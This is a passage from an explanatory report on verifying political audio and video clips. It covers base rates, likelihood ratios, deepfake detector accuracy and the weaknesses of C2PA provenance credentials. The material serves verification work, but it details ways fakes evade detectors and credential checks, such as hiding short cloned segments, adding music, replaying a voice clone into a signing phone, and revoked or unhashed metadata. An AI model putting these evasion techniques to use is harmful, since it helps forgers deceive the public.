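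Selection also hides some fakes, because fact-checkers don't write about forgeries that raise no suspicion or that stay inside private chats. Van Ess's tally lists WhatsApp as the platform for only three claims, although it lists no single platform for most claims. So the published record overrepresents fakes relative to authentic clips, and among the fakes it probably overrepresents clumsy and widely shared ones.

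An AI fact-checker needs to know what share of the clips its users send in are fake. Users, like professionals, are more likely to pick out fakes than authentic clips, though probably by a smaller margin. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact (2026), only 3% of British adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video is genuine or AI-generated. If users of the imaginary platform ask about 1 in 100 fakes and 1 in 1,000 authentic clips, the odds that a clip is fake are 10 times higher among the clips they send in than on the platform as a whole. Those odds are then 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, which is far from both the 1% and the 50%.

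A chatbot's operator can measure how often quotes and clips are fabricated by drawing a random sample of attribution questions from its logs and having people investigate each one. Suppose they confirm 90 of 200 sampled claims, refute 70 and can't settle 40. Of the settled claims, 56% are genuine, but the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Leaked calls are harder to settle than broadcast speeches, so they will be overrepresented among the unsettled cases. A base rate based only on settled cases will therefore be least reliable for the kind of clip where the fact-checker most needs it.

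### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases used to calculate a base rate, and any clip belongs to many such groups. For example, the AI-generated video of JD Vance asking for "another chance" was a video of a US politician, a viral post on X, and a TikTok upload with an AI label. The label makes it almost certain that the video is synthetic, but knowing that it shows a US politician barely helps.

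If a user asks whether a finance minister really called pensioners "a burden", the answer's starting point should depend on the form in which the remark arrived.

- A leaked private call from an unknown source is easy to fake and hard to check, and published counts are little help with it.
- A campaign advert has a named sponsor, and the target's staff will go through every line. The Schumer and Talarico adverts both used synthetic video, and both contained words that the target really had spoken or written. The share of adverts made with AI therefore says little about whether a quoted line is real.
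- Invented lines are easy to expose in a broadcast speech, so trimming and false captions are more common problems.
- A quote card is a picture of a person with a quotation printed beside it. Anyone can make one in a few minutes without AI, and there is no voice to examine. Many cards copy real quotations from the news, and many others don't.

The table gives each of these four classes an invented starting probability. Each row shows how that probability changes after one more piece of evidence, which is either three times as likely if the minister said the words as if they did not, or the reverse.

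| Form of the remark | Starting probability that the minister said it | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast speech | 95% | 98% | 86% |
| Campaign advert | 70% | 88% | 44% |
| Quote card | 40% | 67% | 18% |
| Leaked private call | 20% | 43% | 8% |

The same evidence that makes the broadcast speech almost certainly genuine leaves the leaked call more likely fake than genuine. With moderate evidence like this, the choice of reference class affects the conclusion more than the evidence does.

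A narrow class resembles the case in hand more closely, but it may contain only a handful of settled cases. A broad class has plenty of cases, most of which differ from the one in hand. A standard compromise is to use the narrow class and let the broad one stand in for a fixed number of extra cases:

estimate = (k + m × p) / (n + m)

The estimate is (k + mp) / (n + m), where n is the number of settled cases in the narrow class, k is the number of those that were genuine, p is the genuine share in the broad class, and m is the number of cases the broad class counts as. Suppose there are four settled leaked calls involving ministers in one country, and three were genuine. The genuine share for leaked political calls everywhere is 20%, and the operator sets m to 10. The estimate is (3 + 2) / 14, or 36%, compared with 75% from the four cases alone. With 100 settled calls, 75 of them genuine,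 the estimate would be 70%, because the narrow class would have enough cases to outweigh the broad one. The operator chooses m by judging how much ministers in that country might differ from everyone else.

The operator should set the list of classes before looking at individual claims. Otherwise a system or person can reach almost any answer by choosing a convenient description of the clip. Classes that refer to a particular politician or party need extra care. If fact-checkers examine one party's politicians more often, or if forgers profit more from faking them, the records will show more fakes of that party. A system that starts from those records will be more likely to dismiss authentic recordings of that party's politicians.

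When two reference classes are both defensible, the system can run the calculation with each. If the remark comes out at 85% with one and 40% with the other, the system should tell the user that the answer depends on which class it uses.

### Counting the clip's existence only once

There are two correct ways to start the calculation, and mixing them produces badly wrong answers. One is to start with the probability that the person had made such a remark, as judged before any clip appeared. The clip's existence is then new evidence with its own likelihood ratio. The minister example used this method and gave 67% with the ratio of 200 for expensive forgery.

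The other way is to start from clips and ask how often clips of this kind turn out to be real. In the same example, 200 of the 299 tapes that surfaced were real, which again gives 67%. That figure already accounts for the existence of a tape, because every case in the count has one. A system that looks up this 67% and then reasons that a recording is 200 times as likely if the minister made the remark counts the tape twice. It multiplies odds of 200 to 99 by 200 and reports a probability of 99.8%.

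For further evidence E, the correct calculation from a clip-based start is:

odds(said it, given the clip and E) = odds(said it, given the clip) × P(E if said it, given the clip) / P(E if not, given the clip)

Everything on the right is conditional on the clip, so the clip is not counted as separate evidence. The same is true of every base rate in this section that comes from circulating clips.

The same mistake can happen with other features. To check for it, a fact-checker can ask whether every case in the reference class has the feature. A base rate drawn from clips on anonymous accounts already reflects their anonymity, and one drawn from viral clips already reflects virality. If the base rate comes from questions that users sent to the chatbot, the fact that a user was suspicious enough to ask should not lower the odds further. If the user gives a reason, such as having been in the room,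 that is new evidence.

The opposite mistake is to ignore the clip. A chatbot might put the probability that the minister said such a thing at 1% and stop there, without considering how an apparent recording came to exist. Where forgery is hard, it would be dismissing strong evidence.

### How much "out of character" should lower the odds

A remark that clashes with everything a politician has said before is less likely to be real, other things being equal. But people tend to overestimate how much less likely, because they compare the remark with everything the politician says rather than with the real clips that circulate. Those clips are mostly surprising too, since people rarely share a clip of a finance minister praising fiscal discipline.

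An AI fact-checker that starts from circulating clips must compare the fake clips with the real clips in circulation, rather than with everything the politician has said. In a hypothetical example, 1% of a politician's remarks are out of character, as are 20% of the real clips in circulation and 40% of the fake ones. Suppose the fact-checker starts with even odds that a clip is real, then finds that the remark is out of character. Using the 1% figure gives a likelihood ratio of 1/40 and a probability of about 2% that the clip is real. The correct ratio is 20% / 40%, or 1/2, which gives a probability of 33%.

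What the 40% might look like in practice depends on what forgers want. The Farage forger chose a topic Farage had really spoken about, and Merkel's supposed confession gives her a motive that would suit her opponents. Another EDMO case, from January, was an invented statement by the Czech MEP Danuše Nerudová that Russia was "bombarding" Czechia with freezing weather, which seems meant to make her look ridiculous. Drolsbach and Pröllochs found some evidence that implausibility is a warning sign. In a sample of 3,000 misleading posts, the AI-generated ones scored slightly lower for believability than the others, and 30% of them were about entertainment, against 17% of the others. However, GPT-4-turbo made those ratings too, and because all the posts were misleading, the result doesn't show how believable the fakes are compared with authentic clips.

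A recording of private speech should lose less credibility for sounding out of character than a recording of public speech. Nixon's Oval Office tape and the recording of Junichi Fukuda mattered because they clashed with how the men presented themselves in public. An AI fact-checker's training data on a politician comes mainly from speeches, interviews and news reports, so it contains little evidence of how the politician talks on the phone. The data may also be out of date, since politicians change their positions after it was collected.

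A startling remark is more suspicious when it supposedly comes from a prepared speech, mostly because a real one would have made headlines. The fact-checker can look for those headlines, and finding none is much stronger evidence of fabrication than the remark's oddness.

An out-of-character remark can also be real but mean something different in context. Netanyahu did say the words "America deserved 9/11", and a system that assumed he would never say them would have called authentic footage fake. When a clip sounds wrong for the speaker, the fact-checker should check the surrounding minutes for a quotation, a joke or a splice before concluding that the clip is AI-generated.

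For a clip that is already circulating and whose content is surprising in an ordinary way, a ratio of around a half is a sensible starting point, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. A ratio below a tenth needs more definite evidence than a feeling that the person wouldn't say that. The conflicting dates in the manipulated Tharoor interview are evidence of this kind, and they would count heavily against the clip even if the words sounded exactly like him.

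## What forensic detectors can and cannot show

The conflicting dates for the Tharoor clip came from outside the file. A fact-checker can also examine the file itself with a detector, which is software that uses traces in the sound or pixels to score how likely a file is to be synthetic. Two measures of a detector's accuracy are its sensitivity, the share of fakes it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of authentic files it flags.

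In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried commercial detectors on political images and videos from social media, and four of the tools were right less than 65% of the time. Several companies claim accuracy above 98% for their detectors.

### How a detector reaches its score

A speech detector learns from thousands of recordings that its developers have labelled authentic or synthetic. Schäfer and Steinebach, in *Reality Check*, tested five such detectors for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research. One of the two strongest handles a new recording as follows:

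1. It takes about four seconds of sound.
2. A large speech model converts the sound into a long list of numbers that describe it.
3. A smaller network reduces that list to one score, and in this detector a higher score means "more likely authentic".
4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns the score into a percentage, so that 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes 95%.
5. The software compares the result with a threshold and labels the recording authentic or fake.

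The percentage is not the probability that a clip is authentic. For this detector, the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was a score of 2.51 on laboratory recordings and 3.11 on celebrity clips from social media. A clip that scored 2.8, or "94% authentic", would pass with the laboratory threshold and fail with the social media one.

Detection software can score a longer recording in four-second pieces and average the results, which can hide a short fake passage. Suppose a one-minute call contains eight seconds of cloned speech. If the two fake pieces each score 90% fake and the other 13 each score 10%, the average is 21%, and the call passes as authentic.

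Video detectors also work on samples. A typical detector picks 32 evenly spaced frames, often crops each to the face, scores them separately and averages the scores. Others examine runs of frames together to look for unnatural motion. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) report in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* that most of the useful signal in their detector came from single frames. Some of that signal probably comes from the way many generators compose a small internal version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves faint regular patterns in the pixels. Watermark readers instead look for a signal that the generator's maker added on purpose.

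Many video detectors analyze only the picture, not the sound. Most of the picture in the fake Nigel Farage clip was real footage, so such a detector could have found traces of forgery only where the forger had altered the picture.

### What a human examiner adds

Examiners can look for faults in a recording, such as splices, and then ask what caused them. A splice can appear as a sudden break on a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time. In January 2024 Hany Farid analysed a recording in which a school principal in Maryland seemed to make racist remarks. Scientific American's *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection* reported that his model classified the audio as AI-generated and that he found signs of splicing at five points. He called AI generation likely but not certain. A forger might have made the splices by joining synthetic snippets, or someone might have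 cut a real conversation to shorten it or protect people's identities. Farid therefore wanted to know who had recorded the clip, where and when, and who had leaked it.

With video, examiners compare the lips with the sound. The team that labelled clips for Chandra and colleagues treated crisp lips that matched the words exactly as a sign of authenticity, and lips that matched only roughly as a sign of AI. If the lips and the sound didn't match at all, the team looked for the original, since the clip might have been dubbed in the ordinary way. This comparison doesn't work when the footage is too poor to show the lips clearly.

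Missing breaths can be a sign that a voice is synthetic. In February 2026 a fake audio clip spread in which a supposed victim of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein accused Bill and Hillary Clinton of abuse. Briceño and Tuquero (2026), in *This isn’t ‘newly leaked’ audio from an Epstein victim about the Clintons*, asked several specialists to listen. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo found a 13-second stretch without an audible breath, and sentences that cut to silence instead of fading into room sound. Hafiz Malik of the University of Michigan–Dearborn thought it unlikely that a person would talk for two minutes at one pace without pausing. None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A real recording can sound much the same after a podcast editor removes breaths and background hiss, and a careful forger can add breaths.

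Examiners can also compare the voice with known samples of the speaker. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force passes suspicious clips from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes how one team made its own AI clone of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with a supposed recording of him. This method takes rare skill and plenty of authentic speech, which may not exist for a lesser-known figure such as a deputy mayor. Comparison is also better at ruling a speaker out than at confirming one, because good clones and good impressionists are both meant to match the speaker's voice.

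### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen authentic file. A detector with an AUC of 1 ranks every fake above every authentic file, and one with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than a coin toss. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate authentic files as more suspicious than fakes.

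Until 2024, open-source detectors had AUCs close to 1 on the collections researchers used to test them. Chandra and colleagues then assembled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated during 2024, in 52 languages. On this material, the AUC of the video detector GenConViT fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and that of the speech detector AASIST fell from 1.00 to 0.43. GenConViT, at its normal threshold, missed half of the fakes and flagged 31% of the authentic videos as fake, while one speech detector labelled everything fake.

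Commercial detectors did better. Among versions available in December 2024, the best video detector had an AUC of 0.79 and was right 78% of the time. The best audio detector had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 89% of the time.

The audio scores are probably too high because of how Chandra and colleagues labelled recordings. When they couldn't trace a recording to a source, they called it fake only if something about it seemed wrong and at least two commercial detectors scored it above 80%. Otherwise they could label it "unknown", and they left unknowns out of the test. A voice clone good enough to fool the detectors was therefore more likely to be excluded than counted as a miss. They acknowledge that this probably helps to explain the strong audio scores.

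Old training data caused much of the collapse. After retraining on 60% of the collection, GenConViT reached 0.82 on the rest and AASIST reached 0.91. All these figures come from software and fakes that are now about two years old.

### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

Detectors trained on older fakes have again performed poorly on videos from newer generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on five-second silent clips, 271 of them real and 2,420 made with seven recent video generators. Each generated clip showed one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. All nine had been trained on the same 2019 collection of manipulated faces, whereas the newer generators create the whole scene.

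Retraining helped, but unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single generator and tested it on other kinds of scene. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. It reached at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at 0.70 on the fourth. When they retrained it on clips from a different generator, the average fell to 0.72.

Companies that constantly retrain their detectors get better results. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report on a detector from their own firm, BitMind, which runs a competition that keeps supplying new fakes. The detector's April 2026 version scored 0.82 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos. On videos from more recent generators, the November 2025 version scored 0.86 and the April version 0.94. Richings and colleagues measured how their detector aged. It had an AUC above 0.998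 on current fakes, but the share of fakes it caught dropped by more than 30% when they were made with techniques from six months later.

People now also use general-purpose chatbots as detectors. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues gave several of them 173 political videos. GPT-5 did best, with an AUC of 0.85, ahead of the three commercial detectors they tested on video. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-5. The paid chatbots could also search the web, so some of their success may have come from finding existing fact-checks. If a chatbot's verdict relies on a fact-check, an AI fact-checker that finds the same one in its own search would count it twice.

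Speech detectors vary even more. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.45% across 14 public test sets. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies the same share of fake and authentic files. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) says that nine of 11 downloadable detectors got between 48% and 63% of clips right on a test with equal numbers of fake and authentic clips. That claim comes from a company selling a rival product, but it agrees with independent results. In *RVCBench* (2026), the detector AASIST had an equal error rate of 0% on speech from one voice generator and 57% on speech from another.

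Schäfer and Steinebach's study is closest to the work of an AI fact-checker. Their detectors were trained on a recent laboratory collection and tested on 1,470 videos, nearly all from Instagram. The best equal error rate was 38%, compared with 6% in the laboratory. Even 38% is optimistic, because calculating it requires choosing a threshold after seeing the correct answers. When the researchers scored whole recordings and fixed the threshold at 50% in advance, all three detectors they tested this way classified every recording as authentic.

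The Instagram test may make speech detectors look worse than they are. The collection labels whole videos as fake, so if some of them pair a false face with a real voice, a detector that correctly passes the voice is marked wrong. The researchers also used software to remove music, which could have disturbed the traces that detectors look for. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 6% and 38%.

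People are no substitute for forensic detectors. The student volunteers in the DF26 study spotted 53% of its fake videos and wrongly called 24% of the real ones fake. They caught 25% of the fakes from one generator, about the same rate at which they flagged real videos. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 listeners, found that people still recognise about 71% of synthetic voices, nearly the same as in earlier work, but that their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 73% to 64%.

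A good, recently updated video detector will probably reach an AUC of a little over 0.8 on clips from social media. An AI fact-checker that uses a free fake-speech detector from a few years ago should assume its results are nearly useless until tests on similar clips show otherwise.

### Why detectors fail on the clips people send

Most clips are degraded by the time they reach a fact-checker. Platforms compress every upload, and each repost compresses it again, which weakens the faint traces that detectors use. WITNESS's specialists could not reach a conclusion about a suspected AI video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky because its resolution was too low.

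Re-recorded clips are even harder for detectors to assess, because the copy carries traces of the new microphone and the room along with whatever remains of the original. In one 2025 case from Tehran, the clip was a recording of security footage playing on a monitor. In another case, the file that was supposed to contain a WhatsApp conversation with former Bolivian president Evo Morales was a recording of the audio playing on a second device.

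Noise and overlapping voices reduce detectors' confidence too. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) contrasts two earlier cases. A clip that seemed to feature Russia's president had one speaker and no background noise, so the specialists considered the results more reliable. In a clip that seemed to feature Georgia's president, loud music obscured important traces. A forger can add music in seconds, and speech detectors tested on Deepfake-Eval-2024 were about 18% less accurate on clips with music even after retraining, mostly because they missed more fakes.

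Detectors' accuracy also depends on language. In WITNESS's 2025 cases, specialists warned that their tools were less accurate for Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan dialects of Arabic, because the training data lacked them. The specialists often didn't know the language, so they couldn't catch the tools' mistakes by ear. Most training speech is also calm and read aloud. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that modern generators can produce laughs, sighs and whispers, and that researchers have seldom tested detectors on such speech. The same gap could lead detectors to flag an authentic recording of someone shouting at an aide as fake.

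Harmless editing can lead a detector to flag a real recording as AI. This happened in Georgia with a video used as evidence in a legal case against protesters, which contained blurred areas and a red circle added to point out a detail. The specialists recognised these as normal editing, but an automated system that passed the flag on to a user would have helped to discredit a real recording. News tickers, captions and logos are also overlays, so a fact-checker should find the cleanest copy of a clip before running a detector. It should treat an inconclusive result as no evidence either way.

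### What a clean result leaves open

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated speech would not flag the impressionist's voice in the fake Kamala Harris clip or the edited Trump speech on *Panorama*, because neither is AI-generated.

WITNESS dealt with a leaked call in which the Georgian churchman Dorote Yurashvili seemed to withdraw his support for protesters. The fact-checkers asked whether AI had made the audio and whether the man on the call was Yurashvili. A detector can help only with the first question. Wojciak and anlen add that showing that a recording is free of AI is much harder than finding signs of AI, because it takes deeper analysis and local knowledge.

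### Turning a result into a likelihood ratio

A detector's two error rates are enough to turn its verdict into evidence:

odds of a fake after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / false-positive rate

odds of a fake after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate)

If a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 8, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. When 10% of clips are fake, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 8 to 9 after a flag, a probability of 47%. Out of 1,000 such clips, the detector flags 80 of the 100 fakes and 90 of the 900 authentic clips, so most flagged clips are authentic even though the detector is fairly good. After a clean result, the probability of a fake drops from 10% to about 2%.

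Applying the same formulas to the test results above gives very different ratios.

| Who or what judged the clips | Fakes flagged | Authentic clips flagged | A flag multiplies the odds of a fake by | A clean result multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech detector on 14 public test sets | 98.5% | 1.5% | 68 | 0.015 |
| Best speech detector on Instagram videos | 62% | 38% | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| BitMind's detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, normal threshold | 58% | 14% | 4.2 | 0.48 |
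| The same detector, strict threshold | 24% | 1% | 24 | 0.77 |
| Volunteers watching silent videos | 53% | 24% | 2.2 | 0.62 |
| Listeners judging voices | 71% | 36% | 2.0 | 0.45 |

Applying the ratio of 68 to an Instagram clip would be a serious mistake, because the error rates have to come from material like the clip, in the same language and with similar compression.

The two BitMind rows show the effect of the threshold. With the strict setting, a flag is strong evidence, but a clean result means almost nothing because the detector misses three fakes in four. Wrongly calling a real recording fake can do great harm, so a strict threshold suits an AI fact-checker, as long as it doesn't present clean results as evidence that recordings are real. If the vendor publishes only sensitivity, readers can't calculate either ratio. BitMind's detector caught 80% of the new synthetic videos in its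 competition stream from late June and early July 2026, but the stream held no authentic videos, so the test couldn't measure a false-positive rate.

The ratio of a detector's hit rate to its false alarm rate is unreliable when the test is small. In Lin and colleagues' set of 173 political videos, 141 were fake, so software that called everything fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, more often than any commercial tool they tested on video. Their figures imply that GPT-5 flagged 89 of the 141 fakes and 2 of the 32 authentic videos, for a ratio of about 10. One more false alarm would have lowered the ratio to less than 7.

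A detector's raw score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a file is fake. Miyachi and Uys do not correct their detector's scores, and on Deepfake-Eval-2024, about 87% of the files it scored at about 65% fake were fake. On a large set of degraded images, the detector was badly overconfident. The probability also depends on how common fakes are, so a score that corresponds to an 87% chance of being fake when half the files are fake corresponds to a much lower chance when one in a hundred is.

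All of these ratios concern the file, but users want to know about the person. To get from one to the other, a fact-checker needs to estimate how often clips of true and false remarks are synthetic. Suppose that among leaked calls, 5% of the clips with genuine remarks are synthetic recreations, and 90% of the clips with false remarks are synthetic, while the remaining 10% are the work of impressionists and editors. With the 80% and 10% detector:

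- the chance of a flag if the person said the words is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%
- the chance of a flag if the person didn't is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%

A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the person said the words by 0.135 / 0.73, or about 0.18. A clean result multiplies them by 0.865 / 0.27, or about 3.2. If the leaked call starts with a 20% chance that the person said the words, as in the earlier table of reference classes, a flag lowers that chance to about 4% and a clean result raises it to 44%, still below even odds.

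In campaign adverts like the Schumer and Talarico ones, the ratio can be close to 1, because a party may use synthetic video for both real and invented quotations.

### Why five detectors are not five witnesses

A second detector may add little evidence, because detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors each flag 80% of fakes and 10% of authentic clips. If their mistakes were independent, two flags would multiply the odds of a fake by 8 × 8 = 64. But suppose that when one flags a fake, the other also flags it 90% of the time, and that when one wrongly flags an authentic clip, the other does too 70% of the time. Both then flag 72% of fakes and 7% of authentic clips, so two flags multiply the odds by about 10, compared with 8 for one flag. From odds of 1 to 9, two flags give a probability of 53%, whereas a system that assumed independence would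 report 88%.

In DF26, eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 0.5 on clips from the generator Grok Imagine 1.0, so they tended to rate the fakes as more authentic than the real clips. Someone who took a vote among the detectors would have become more confident in the wrong answer. The detectors were trained on the same data, none of which looked like Grok's output.

Combining detectors helps more when they work differently. BitMind's image detector combines four networks of different designs, each of which fails badly on some kind of fake. One had an AUC of 0.21 on a set of face swaps where two others scored 0.95. The combination's AUC never fell below 0.85 on any of 31 kinds of fake image. But evidence from outside the file, such as a traceable source, is much less likely than a second detector to repeat the first one's mistakes.

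To combine the results of several detectors properly, an operator can run them all on the same clips of known origin and record how often each pattern of results occurs among the fakes and among the authentic clips. The ratio of those two rates for a pattern such as three flags out of four then accounts for the overlap between the detectors.

### Adding a detector to a fact-checking system

*Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra evidence always helps an AI fact-checker, even when the evidence is weak, using pictures with captions. The fact-checker uses a language model to plan web searches and other checks. Two AI agents then debate the evidence, one sceptical and one supportive, and a third gives the verdict. A second version also received a detector's verdict on the picture, "real" or "fake", with its confidence.

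The detector made the system worse. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of its calls that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds, fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on one set of claims and from 0.55 to 0.51 on a harder set. A perfect score is 1. The researchers put the overall loss at 0.04 to 0.08. The detectors alone scored no more than 0.53 on either set.

Most of the false claims in the easier set paired an ordinary picture with a false caption, so the detector often reported "real" for a false claim, and the system treated that as support for the claim. The harder set had more altered pictures, but the changes were often too small for the detector to detect. In one case, the detector missed a face swap. The system stopped examining the picture early, both debating agents cited the detector's verdict, and the claim passed as true.

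Evidence weighted by the correct likelihood ratio shouldn't make verdicts worse on average, so the loss suggests that the system gave the detector's output too much weight, even though its designers had described the output as auxiliary evidence. An AI fact-checker would do better to receive something like "this result multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.5" than "real, 97% confidence", though Sagar and colleagues didn't test that.

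The tests also left out sound and video, and their result probably carries over only in part. Broadcast speeches are much like captioned pictures. The usual deception is a false caption or a missing minute, searches find the full speech, and a clean detector result could lead the system to accept a misleading clip. A leaked call is different because the voice is the main evidence that the person said anything. Evidence that the voice is synthetic undermines the claim directly, and a search may find nothing else. A detector could help there, but only if it can handle noisy phone recordings, on which speech detectors perform badly.

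Detectors were useful alongside other evidence in the case of the fake Clinton audio. Four of the five models on the University at Buffalo's DeepFake-O-Meter rated it likely to be AI-generated, and two researchers at Northwestern University found that 67 of 83 algorithms rated it more likely fake than real. ElevenLabs' own classifier rated it very likely to have been made with the company's software. For the reasons above, 67 flags are much weaker evidence than 67 independent findings would be, but the breathing and the clipped sentence endings also suggested that the audio was fake.

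Briceño and Tuquero, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also traced the audio to a November 2025 video by The People's Voice, a frequent source of misinformation that had recently published another AI-generated recording of a supposed whistleblower. They found no verified report of such allegations by any victim. One post named the speaker as Virginia Giuffre, who had died in April 2025, and they found no evidence that anyone had released audio of her since. The publisher's record and the lack of verified reports don't depend on how the clip sounds, so they would have counted heavily against it even if a better voice generator had been used and all 83 algorithms had failed to detect it.

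## What provenance metadata and watermarks can and cannot show

Some cameras, editing programs and AI generators deliberately add traces to their files, unlike the accidental traces that detectors look for. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file about how and when someone made or edited it, and with what tools. A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in its output so that software can recognise it. Finding either can be much stronger evidence than a detector's score. But most clips, real or fake, arrive with neither, so finding nothing usually means little.

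### How a Content Credential works

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its signed record, the Content Credential, works like a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Version 2.3, from January 2026, extended the standard to live video, so broadcasters can sign a speech as it goes out. The current version is 2.4.

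Suppose someone in the audience films a finance minister's speech on a phone that supports the standard. The phone then makes the credential in five steps:

1. It records statements about the video, which C2PA calls assertions. They can include the phone's model, the place, and the action that produced the file, here "created".
2. It runs the video through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number. The same data always gives the same number, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. The phone stores the number as another assertion.
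3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a record that C2PA calls the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
5. It embeds all of this in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer. It can also add a time-stamp from an outside authority, as evidence that the record existed by a certain moment.

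If a forger cuts the word "not" out of the minister's sentence, the video no longer matches the stored hash. If the forger replaces the hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches the claim, and if the forger changes the claim, the signature check fails. The forger can still remove the credential, or sign the altered video with a different key, in which case the certificate identifies a different signer.

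Software that reads credentials, known as a validator, repeats these checks. It also checks that the certificate was in date and that it traces back to an issuer on C2PA's list of trusted issuers. A credential that passes every check is "Trusted", and one that fails only the last is "Valid". A forger can sign a fabricated video with a home-made key and get a "Valid" result, so an AI fact-checker should give that result almost no weight unless it knows the signer some other way.

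When an editor trims the video in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new credential that lists the edit and refers to the old one. A fact-checker who sees a cut in that history knows to look for the longer version.

### What a valid credential establishes

A trusted credential shows that a particular signer signed certain statements, and that nobody has since changed the parts of the file that the hash covers. The signer is often a device or a program, so a credential from a phone doesn't identify the person who was holding it. A credential also doesn't show that the statements are true, as C2PA (2025) says explicitly.

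Several clips described earlier could therefore have carried valid credentials. The woman who impersonated Kamala Harris filmed herself, so her video was a real recording. If the BBC had signed its *Panorama* documentary, the credential would have confirmed that the programme came from the BBC and might have listed the cuts, but it could not have shown that they changed the impression Trump's speech gave. Filming a staged scene also produces a valid credential, as does filming a screen with a phone.

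Filming a screen often leaves visible signs, but Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic and Visar Berisha of OriginStory point out in the trade magazine RedTech that re-recorded audio has no reliable equivalent. If someone plays a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone that signs its recordings, the credential will be valid. Both companies sell authentication technology, but the problem they describe is real. OriginStory is developing a microphone with a radar sensor that detects the speaker's moving lungs and vocal folds.

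The sensor would not help much with a leaked call either. It can confirm that a live person spoke into the microphone, but in a call the minister's voice comes out of the other person's phone. The other person could record the call honestly, with a valid credential, and still have been talking to a voice clone.

Fake material can also enter before the signing step. According to *Signing Right Away* (2025), software that receives a fake video stream through tampered hardware will sign it as it would a real one, a problem the paper calls "garbage in, gospel out".

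### Failures in the credential system

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of the standard and tested the tools that read it. In one of their examples, a researcher had shown that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on such an image as valid, while another approved validator reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect users' privacy.

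The researchers also found that someone can replace a credential's time-stamp without validators noticing, because the signed data contains no reference to it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro also leaves the GPS position outside the part of the file that the hash covers, and when the researchers inserted a false position, a validator displayed it.

Neither flaw lets a forger change the minister's words, but either could make a real recording of an old speech appear to come from last week or from another city. A fact-checker should confirm the date and place using sources outside the file, even when the credential is trusted.

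Credentials can also stop working. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had altered the file. Signing certificates expire, and C2PA recommends adding a trusted time-stamp to keep a credential valid after that happens, but not every signer does so. An expired certificate on an old clip is therefore not a sign of tampering. A hash that doesn't match does show that something changed, though it may be only the compression.

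Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that journalists and courts should not rely on the system yet. They report that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions but that version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. Their advice is sound for anyone who would treat a green tick as proof, but a fact-checker can still use a credential as one piece of evidence, preferably after running two validators and checking separately for revocation.

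### What happens to credentials on social media

Most clips that users ask about come from social media, where credentials seldom remain usable. Platforms usually make copies of each video in several sizes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that these copies may look identical to the original, but their data differ, so the hash stored in the credential no longer matches. A platform could sign a new credential that declares the conversion, but according to C2PA, platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt credentials.

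C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online repository, where software can look it up later. The software can use a watermark that contains an identifier, or a fingerprint, which is a description of the picture or sound that stays similar after compression. Fingerprints match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review any credential found with one. That review is essential for attribution claims. The fake clip of Nigel Farage used real footage with new audio, so a fingerprint of the picture could lead to a valid credential for the real Budget video. That credential would help a fact-checker locate the original, but it would not apply to the fake.

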